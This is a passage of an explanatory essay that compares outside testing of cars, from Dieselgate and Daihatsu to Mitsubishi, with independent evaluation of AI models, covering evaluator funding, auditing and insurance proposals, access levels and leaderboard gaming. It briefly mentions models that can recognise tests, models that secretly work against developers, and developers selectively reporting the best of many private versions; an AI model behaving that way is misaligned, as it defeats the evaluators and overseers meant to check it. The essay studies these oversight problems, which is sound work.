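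Fiat Chrysler settled with the American authorities in January 2019 without admitting wrongdoing, at a cost of about $800 million including compensation for owners. In 2022 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy and agreed to pay about $300 million more. It admitted calibrating the vehicles to emit less NOx in the official tests than on the road. The university's results had therefore correctly indicated a problem, regardless of who paid for them.

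### 1.6 million claimants in London

Litigation led to much more elaborate testing in England, where about 1.6 million diesel owners sued many carmakers. Outside investors and insurers backed the claims. The owners said their cars, mostly from 2012 to 2018, contained illegal defeat devices, but nobody alleged that any carmaker had copied Volkswagen's software exactly. The High Court heard test cases against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan between October 2025 and March 2026.

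Engineers restored earlier versions of the software in a set of sample vehicles and drove them in the laboratory and on the road. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. In July 2026 the judge in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026) rejected most of the roughly 40 alleged devices. She cleared Ford, Renault and Nissan and upheld one allegation each against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). Leigh Day (2026), a law firm on the claimants' side, counted illegal devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles.

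Outside testers usually report emissions as a multiple of the legal limit. But both sides in London agreed that the limits for these cars applied only in the official laboratory test, so a car that emitted ten times the limit on the road had not broken the law for that reason alone. Cockerill described the multiples that regulators use as "effectively a screening tool". A high multiple is a reason to investigate, but neither a high multiple nor a low one proves whether a car has a defeat device.

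The claimants tried to prove part of their case by analysing the software without measuring exhaust. They argued that if a car recirculated less exhaust outside the test, it must produce more NOx. Cockerill accepted that this was true if nothing else changed, but something else usually does. For example, the exhaust of an engine working hard contains less oxygen, so a smaller amount of recirculated gas can suppress NOx just as well. The claimants had already dropped allegations about two engine functions after tests failed to show the expected effect. Felix Domke had avoided this weakness in his study of Volkswagen's code by also running his car on a dynamometer.

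Exhaust measurements can also vary by 10 percent in either direction when the same laboratory test is repeated, so two runs may differ by about 20 percent even if nothing about the car has changed. Comparisons between short stretches of a drive are less reliable still, because errors that would average out over a full test can dominate a few seconds of data.

The cars were also old by the time engineers tested them. All but one of the standard laboratory tests on the older Peugeot-Citroën cars exceeded the limit, which made it hard to tell whether those cars would have passed when new without the disputed software. Some tests did not go to plan, and in one the testers had left a bonnet open. According to the High Court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the court concluded that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was "entirely satisfactory".

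These problems matter most when the difference being measured is small. An error of 20 percent could hide or mimic the effect of a minor software setting, but it would hardly matter for a gap as large as the one in the Volkswagens of 2013. Cockerill accepted that tests can sometimes reveal a very obvious loss of emission control, and she credited Carder and his colleagues with the research that first led to the discovery of Volkswagen's device. Carder was also an expert witness in the London case, where he agreed that engineers could reasonably calibrate an engine in more than one way.

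The legal definition of a defeat device hurt the claimants even more than the quality of the measurements did. Cockerill ruled that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better there than on the road, and exhaust readings cannot show purpose. Under a broader definition, the claimants would have established at least one device in cars from each of the lead manufacturers. They would still have lost most of their allegations, partly because they had not proved that the settings made the emission controls less effective.

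European judges have read the same words more broadly, as in Deutsche Umwelthilfe's case over Volkswagen's temperature limits. Cockerill declined to follow some of the European rulings made after Britain left the EU. A case based on the same road measurements could therefore succeed in Germany and fail in England.

Courts have ways to deal with evidence that one side has paid for. English rules require experts to put their duty to the court above any duty to the client, and the other side can question them and examine the data. Cockerill criticised three experts for not meeting their obligations and praised others, according to Mosby (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group and Others [2026] EWHC 1753 (KB)*. Fiat Chrysler had no comparable opportunity to ask questions and examine data when it publicly answered the university's report.

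This kind of checking is very expensive. The carmakers asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the claimants warned that their insurance might not cover that amount, according to Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*. Renault said it would pursue the insurers and hedge funds behind the claims. Investors may now be less willing to finance such cases and the testing done for them.

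On 8 October 2026, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers said they would ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

### Ten monkeys and a Volkswagen Beetle

Carmakers have also paid for outside research that the public never saw. In 2014, researchers at the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque, New Mexico, put ten macaques in airtight chambers with cartoons to watch and pumped in exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen Beetle. They used a 1990s Ford pickup for comparison.

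The sponsor was EUGT, a German research group on transport and health. It got all its money from Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW, which wanted evidence that new technology had made diesel safe. But the Beetle did worse than the Ford, and the companies decided not to release the results, according to *How Monkeys Proved to VW That Diesel Can Never Be Safe* (Oge and Cianciolo, 2018). EUGT closed in 2017 amid criticism of its work.

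Margo Oge ran the EPA's transport office until 2012, and the article argues for electric vehicles, so it is not neutral. It also gives the Beetle's emissions as 40 times the legal limit. That figure probably describes the car on the road, because in the experiment the Beetle ran on rollers, where Volkswagen's software would have switched it to its cleaner mode. Volkswagen had provided the car, and the researchers did not know about the software.

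A disappointing result from the cleaner mode would have been even more awkward for the sponsors. But an unpublished experiment on ten monkeys is poor evidence of how diesel exhaust affects people.

The experiment is more useful as a comparison with the West Virginia study. The ICCT was also disappointed by that study's result but published it, while the carmakers kept theirs private. An outside laboratory cannot inform the public if its sponsor controls both the test vehicle and the decision to publish.

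### Auto Bild and the BMW X3

On 24 September 2015, six days after the EPA accused Volkswagen, the German magazine Auto Bild reported that a diesel BMW X3 had emitted more than 11 times the Euro 6 limit for NOx on the road. The figure came from the ICCT. BMW's shares fell almost 10 percent that day before recovering some of the loss. BMW denied manipulating tests.

Auto Bild clarified the same day that it had no evidence of manipulation by BMW. The figure came from a single drive of about an hour, and the magazine lacked the trip details that might have explained it.

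The measurement may well have been accurate. A year earlier, the ICCT had found that modern diesels emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit on average, so 11 times was high but not extraordinary. The mistake was to publish it in a way that let readers assume BMW had cheated as Volkswagen had. Investors had just learned that Volkswagen's high road emissions were due to illegal software, and many evidently concluded the same about BMW.

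The West Virginia engineers had accused nobody, although their evidence against Volkswagen was much stronger than Auto Bild's against BMW. Auto Bild had one result it could not explain, and its clarification came too late to prevent the fall in BMW's shares.

### ADAC's invented votes

The German motoring club ADAC had about 19 million members in 2014 and tested cars in its own laboratory. Members' fees made it largely independent of carmakers, much as subscriptions do for Consumer Reports. Each year it also gave an award to Germany's favourite car, based on a vote by readers of its magazine.

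In January 2014 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that ADAC had inflated the number of votes. The club had claimed 34,299 votes for the winning Volkswagen Golf, but the real number was 3,409. ADAC at first dismissed the report. Its head of communications, Michael Ramstetter, then admitted the falsification and resigned, and the club's president resigned the following month. Auditors from Deloitte found that staff had also changed the order of the cars in the results. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler said they would return their awards.

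The falsified vote was a popularity contest, and nobody showed that ADAC had tampered with its crash or exhaust tests. But a club that invents figures for one purpose gives people a reason to doubt its other figures. ADAC's independence from carmakers did not prevent the falsification, because exaggerating the vote made the club's own award look more important.

Other laboratories can repeat ADAC's exhaust tests on the same models, but they could not recount the votes because only the club had them. After such a scandal, measurements that others can check deserve more trust than results that depend entirely on the organisation's word.

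### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had cheated in side-impact tests, after a whistleblower exposed the problem. Staff had altered the door linings of the test cars to make the plastic less likely to break into sharp edges. The cars that customers bought did not have this alteration. The cheating affected about 88,000 vehicles, sold mainly in South-East Asia and other markets outside Japan.

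In December 2023, an independent committee appointed by Daihatsu reported 174 more irregularities. Together with those already known, they affected 64 models, including some that Daihatsu built for Toyota and other companies. The oldest case dated from 1989. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the sensor that detects a crash in customers' cars. In others, they had entered false information in the test reports. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules and the managers who had imposed them.

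An outside tester who bought one of these cars and crashed it would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the car would usually have passed. Daihatsu and Toyota repeated the tests after the scandal and reported that almost all the cars met the safety standards. Consumer crash-test programmes in Japan and South-East Asia had tested several Daihatsu-built cars without discovering anything wrong.

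A Daihatsu bought for testing has the standard door lining and a working airbag sensor, so a crash test would show whether they protect people. It would not show that the company had used different parts, or a timer, to get the car approved. A tester might have become suspicious by comparing the bought car with the one from the official test, but outsiders had no access to that car or to the company's original test records. Many of the false entries could be found only in those records.

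The fraud still mattered even though most of the cars proved safe. Daihatsu did not know they were safe when it sold them, because it had skipped or altered the tests meant to check this. It stopped all shipments in December 2023 while the authorities checked its vehicles, and in January 2024 the Japanese government decided to revoke the approval of three small truck models.

### Mitsubishi's fuel economy figures

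Mitsubishi's fraud was different, because the cars fell short of their official figures. The company built small cars for Nissan as well as for its own brand. While Nissan was working on the next version, it measured the fuel economy of the existing cars, could not reproduce Mitsubishi's results, and asked Mitsubishi to explain. In April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted that it had understated the rolling and air resistance of 625,000 cars, of which 468,000 carried Nissan's name.

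The company also admitted that since 1991 it had measured resistance by a method that Japanese rules did not allow. When the Japanese government tested the small cars itself, their fuel economy was up to 16 percent below the official figures.

An outside tester could have caught this by buying a car and running a coasting test on a track, which measures the car's true resistance. Repeating the official fuel test would not have been enough if the laboratory had set its rollers using Mitsubishi's figures, because the rollers would have resisted the wheels too little and the test would again have overstated the car's fuel economy.

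Nobody outside the industry seems to have made the track measurement and challenged the company. Coasting tests need a long, flat track and calm weather, and Altroconsumo had avoided them too.

Drivers' fuel records would probably not have exposed the fraud either. Japanese cars commonly used much more fuel in traffic than in the official test, so owners had no obvious reason to blame a larger gap on false data. A large set of records might have shown that Mitsubishi's small cars missed their official figures by more than rival cars did, but not the reason.

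Nissan had advantages that most outside testers lack. It had its own engineers and test tracks, it needed an accurate figure to design the next car, and its name was on most of the cars involved. As Mitsubishi's largest customer for these models, it could also insist on an answer.

Even after the admission, when Mitsubishi retested other models, its staff took more readings than the rules called for and selected the favourable ones. The Japanese government then ran its own tests and found in August 2016 that Mitsubishi had overstated the fuel economy of eight more models.

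## Who pays independent AI evaluators

Insurers, foundations and magazine readers paid for most of the outside testing that caught carmakers gaming vehicle tests, and none of them made money from a flattering result. Foundations also pay for much of the independent AI evaluation. But some evaluators also charge the developers whose models they test, and others use those models free of charge.

### Donations, fees and free computing

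METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income advising the European AI Office.

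METR has become stricter about which donations it accepts. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced models.

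METR does accept free use of developers' models for its own research and for evaluations, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has a similar policy. It took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but it accepts computing credits from six AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

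Credits from a developer make an evaluator less dependent on it than cash would, because they can't pay salaries. But thorough testing uses a lot of computing, and the developer can stop giving credits. IIHS and the West Virginia engineers avoided relying on carmakers for test cars by buying or renting them. An AI evaluator can similarly buy access to a model that is already on sale, if a donor provides the money.

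Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing models), has such a donor. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in large donations since 2022, about $48 million of it from Coefficient Giving, so Epoch could not easily replace that donor. Donors can also have stakes in developers. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000, led an early investment round in Anthropic.

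Epoch also works for the companies it writes about. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all hired it for benchmarks or evaluations, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would let it do more when its work matters most. A diversified portfolio of these stocks would probably include Google's parent company, whose models Epoch tests.

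Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is stricter about shares, saying that evaluators should hold none in the company they evaluate. But evaluators can have other ties to that company. Accenture, a consulting firm Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator, is also a business partner that helps its own clients adopt Anthropic's models.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, thinks developers should pay for evaluations. It generally asks for the market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The fee never depends on the result, and Apollo takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

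Apollo has had other sources of money. *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The AI Security Institute contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Venture investors are funding its new product business, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents.

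The products create two conflicts of interest. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of building and using agents, so it might test a developer that also buys its software. Alarming findings about agents also help sell tools for monitoring them, much as worry about tyre pollution helps Emissions Analytics sell tyre tests. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first, but the other two directors could outvote that one.

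OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers every outside assessor payment or computing credits, and that some decline. No payment depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor may still hope for more work. OpenAI's published contract terms also require assessors to get its written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, but a sponsor with that power could also keep an unwelcome result private, as the German carmakers did with the monkey experiment.

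Some later agreements have better terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment for a six-week study of OpenAI's internal tests, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce must keep results on models for internal use private.

OpenAI chose three other assessors that month, including the AI company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but an evaluator whose owners might sell to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

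### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding is about when Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024. It consisted of several hundred very hard problems that Epoch had commissioned from mathematicians, and the best models then solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed the funding only after that announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

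OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch would check results on problems OpenAI had not seen. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

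Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But people who saw the score in December could not take into account that OpenAI had paid for the test and had most of the answers. Carmakers also know IIHS's crash tests in advance, but IIHS briefs all of them, whereas OpenAI had an advantage over its competitors.

Epoch AI still works with OpenAI on FrontierMath. In 2026 OpenAI engaged it to audit the benchmark's data and to build a tool for checking solutions to open problems. But Epoch now lists this work publicly and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

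### Licensed private verifiers

Donors are unlikely to pay for routine audits of every large developer, so under most plans for regulation the industry would pay. The plans differ in who would choose the auditor and what the auditor would lose by passing a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What a careless verifier could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation, as now | Usually the developer | Donors, the developer or both | Its reputation |
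| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Its reputation and licence |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's own capital, up to the policy limit |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Its reputation and future work from the fund |

Supporters of licensed verifiers want the state to set the safety outcomes and let private organisations compete to check whether developers achieve them. They argue that officials understand models less well than developers do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Europe's outdated driving cycle supports the second point.

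*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Gabriel Weil, 2026) describes several attempts to put the idea into law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit how the developers handle risk and report to federal overseers. Congress had not passed it by early December.

In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't make the companies immune. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from liability lawsuits, but it failed.

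Weil writes that under all three schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. European carmakers also usually chose and paid their technical services.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit requirement guarantees work for auditors, but it makes them independent only if the rules also stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one.

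*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards against this. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies.

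Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch, which could gain from more demand for audits, so this recommendation goes somewhat against their interest in easy fees.

### Weil's case for insurers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks licensing cannot fix the conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid agencies to rate them and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. AI verifiers competing for clients would likewise have an incentive to be lenient. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but identifying them requires expertise, and the government would be using private verifiers because it lacks that expertise.

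Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer caused, so it would have a financial reason to find out how dangerous the developer's models and practices were. It could hire an independent evaluator to do this and make coverage conditional on the developer fixing any problems the evaluator found. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge the models itself.

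In 1894, fire insurers backed the American laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that might burn down the buildings they insured. Manufacturers pay UL today, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones who would get hurt. AI can harm people who never bought it, so customers' demand for safety is a weaker check.

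The second example is IIHS. Weil argues that it keeps its ratings honest because the car insurers that fund it also pay for crashes. IIHS's investigation of cars reinforced on only one side supports this argument.

### Where the comparison with IIHS fails

Car insurers sell policies to drivers, so a carmaker with a bad rating can't punish them by taking its business elsewhere. It can't buy a good rating from IIHS either. An AI insurer's customer would be the developer, which could look for another insurer if the first one demanded expensive precautions. Weil responds that an insurer that charges too little will pay for its mistake in claims, whereas a hired auditor will not. But this deters underpricing only if claims arrive often enough.

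Car insurers receive claims constantly and can see from them how individual car models perform. Researchers could also check IIHS's ratings against years of data on driver deaths. An AI insurer would have little comparable evidence about severe accidents, so it might not know for a long time whether the precautions it required were the right ones.

Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks without a record of losses. They insured satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and nuclear insurance pools priced coverage for reactors that had never melted down. Some insurers already cover chatbot errors and other failures of AI systems. When there is little evidence, an insurer can charge more, which would reward developers for making their models easier to evaluate.

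These examples show that insurers can set a price, but they are weaker evidence that insurers can tell which precautions work. An insurer that can't tell can protect itself by charging a high premium, but the premium makes AI safer only if the insurer lowers it for measures that prevent accidents. Losses from chatbot errors may be a poor guide to which measures would prevent a catastrophe.

A harder problem is that the worst losses could exceed what an insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer has $20 billion to pay claims, and a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year. A premium based on that loss would reflect only 2 percent of the expected damage.

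Weil accepts this limit and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. For such risks, Weil would keep targeted public oversight and require insurers to disclose their assessments, with liability for false ones. Every frontier developer might also have to contribute after a catastrophe caused by any of them. American nuclear operators already have a similar duty under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which gives each a financial interest in the others' safety.

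Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses would make catastrophe less likely, because preventing either requires secure models, strong containment and close monitoring. In July 2026, for example, a breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face exposed weak safeguards and failed containment. The overlap is plausible for security but less certain for a dangerous tendency that appears only in rare conditions, because it might lead to no small claims from which the insurer could learn of the danger.

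### When insurance makes an industry safer

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

Trout first considers why an industry might take too little care without insurance. A company may be unable to pay for the harm it could cause, may be racing its rivals for customers, or may have overconfident founders. The more of these problems there are, the more an insurer could help. Whether an insurer does help depends on the kind of risk, the customer, the insurer and the structure of the market.

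Insurers can inspect their customers, set conditions for coverage and make them bear part of each loss. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But Trout also cites critics who found insurers underpricing risks to win market share, or encouraging customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout expects insurance to do the least good for small risks and accidents that harm a product's own buyers, since customers already punish unsafe products. It could do the most good for catastrophes that harm other people, and Trout wants to use it against them even though ordinary policies usually exclude such risks. Weil has a different emphasis and trusts insurers mainly with losses they can afford to pay.

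The two risks need different markets. Trout favours a narrow requirement that would lead to one specialised insurer for a few major developers, preferably one owned by its policyholders (a mutual). Trout rejects a broad requirement that many competing insurers could satisfy with shallow coverage. A developer could not meet the narrow requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the business it covers. Trout does not expect the specialised insurer to appear unless the government requires it.

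A single insurer would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers shop around, because it could not lose customers to a more lenient rival. If that insurer were a mutual, developers would also share the cost of one another's accidents and so have reason to insist on precautions. But they would then own the organisation that judged them. No carmaker owns IIHS, and a crash laboratory owned jointly by Ford, Toyota and General Motors would have had less reason to expose carmakers that reinforced only one side of their cars.

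Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which stands to gain from wider use of AI insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, which AIUC did not fund. AIUC has its own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance for companies whose agents meet it.

AIUC's business is closer to ordinary product insurance than to the catastrophe insurer Trout recommends. Trout's analysis suggests that insurers usually add less in such markets, so it does not simply support what AIUC sells. A legal requirement could still create a large new market for a specialist like AIUC.

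### A pooled fund

A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. One large developer could therefore contribute more than IIHS spent in 2023.

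An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum standards for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Brundage has also raised pooled funding as an option, according to MINT Research.

Koivula and Tlaie compare their plan to the origins of TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV Nord later became one of the technical services that carmakers could choose and pay, which is a less encouraging precedent. The proposed fund would avoid that arrangement because developers would not choose their assessors.

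Pooling money does not remove an interest that all the contributors share. The three carmakers that paid for the monkey experiment all hoped for the same result. AI developers compete with each other, but they might all prefer assessors who don't delay new models. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, so the fund's independence would depend on who sat on its board and whether assessors could publish without the contributors' approval.

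Developers could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a damaging report. A compulsory levy would prevent this. American carmakers' certification fees already work somewhat like one, since no carmaker can cut the EPA's budget by withholding them. But Congress can still cut that budget, and a public fund for AI evaluators would be exposed to the same political pressure.

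## What AI evaluators can examine, and models that recognise tests

A pooled fund would free AI evaluators from relying on a developer's money, but the developer would still control the model. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and publish the result without anyone's permission. An AI evaluator usually sends questions over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers, under the developer's terms. Some models can also recognise a test, as Volkswagen's software could.

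### Buying a car and renting a model

A car stays the same after the tester drives it away, and another laboratory can buy one like it to check the result. The provider of a hosted AI model can change it at any time, so a second evaluator may not be testing the same system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it once an important assumption no longer holds.

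The evaluator also needs an account, which lets the provider see who is asking and what they ask. A provider could give a known evaluator a different model from the one its other customers use. That would be like a carmaker supplying a specially prepared test car, except that the provider could prepare the model after the tester had arrived. There is no public evidence that a provider has done this, but an outsider would find it hard to detect.

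Even an honest provider limits what outsiders can learn. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on use can leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. If a model's safeguards block a request for instructions on making a weapon, the evaluator learns that they worked that time, but not whether the model could have given the instructions without them. Trying to get around the safeguards may break the provider's terms of use.

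Outsiders can't buy access to an AI model before its release, and its developer may use it internally for months without selling it. A carmaker's prototype pollutes very little while it is kept in a garage, but an unreleased AI model can already be writing code and running experiments for its developer.

Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. An evaluator can keep an unchanged copy, run it as often as its computers allow and study its internal workings, all without an account. This is closer to owning a car. Another laboratory can also repeat the test on the same file. But the best-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so the models that evaluators can examine most freely are not usually the most capable.

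### Levels of access and assurance

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill that gap.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the answers (black-box access) | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
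| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words (grey-box access) | Substantial | A release with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and train the model further (white-box access) | Comprehensive | A very large advance, or a release that depends on the result |

The West Virginia engineers in effect had black-box access to the Volkswagens, while Felix Domke could read the program. White-box access to an AI model reveals less than Domke could see, because nobody can read a model's weights as a list of instructions.

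Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. When a model fails a task, evaluators may need to fix their test and run it again to tell whether the model lacks the ability. Charnock and colleagues describe more than 20 working days as the long end of the range for assessments.

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and software that lets evaluators analyse a model without copying it. Other industries use similar precautions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge,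 however, that some of the software is still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 access that its customers did not get. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), they received early versions of the model, and the deepest access included a model without safety filters and one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This helps testers find dangerous abilities, but Charnock and colleagues would still class it as black-box access. Testers could publish without OpenAI's approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model, which a paying customer could largely do too.

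Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels. It grades how much confidence an audit justifies in a company's overall safety, whereas the access levels describe what an evaluator gets for testing a model. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at how the company manages risk.

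At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company being audited. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no current audit can rule it out. This matters because companies can deceive regulators. CARB approved Audi's 3.0-litre diesels one day after Audi falsely assured it that they had no problem.

### Protection for testers

Suzuki had to sue Consumers Union to put pressure on it, whereas an AI provider can close an evaluator's account with almost no effort or expense, leaving the evaluator with no model to test.

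In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for doing safety research in good faith, provided they follow rules for disclosing what they find. Brundage and colleagues ask developers and lawmakers for such safe harbours, but only for testers who follow established good practice, and without creating a gap in liability for harm.

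The good-faith condition is reasonable, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack could claim to be testing a safeguard. But if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, it can still exclude its critics. An independent body that accredits testers would make the promise more credible.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Outsiders can still find a lot without special access. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard founded in 2023, lets anyone type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn these votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that a few developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best score.

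The researchers combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public. To find unannounced models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the website and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53 percent of battles, but that can be enough to change a model's rank.

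New votes after the release would correct a lead that came only from luck, but not one that came from choosing the version whose style voters liked best. Mitsubishi's staff had done something similar with cars when they took extra resistance readings and kept the favourable ones. The leaderboard also did not guarantee that customers could use the version it ranked. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation and differed from the model Meta released.

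The leading companies also got more data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4 percent of it and Google's 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. The researchers also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The experiment shows that designing a model for this test would raise its score, but not that any particular company did so.

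Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with a stake in the result because its own models compete on the leaderboard. They began to investigate after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its closed rivals. But researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions also took part, and anyone can recheck the calculations that use public records.

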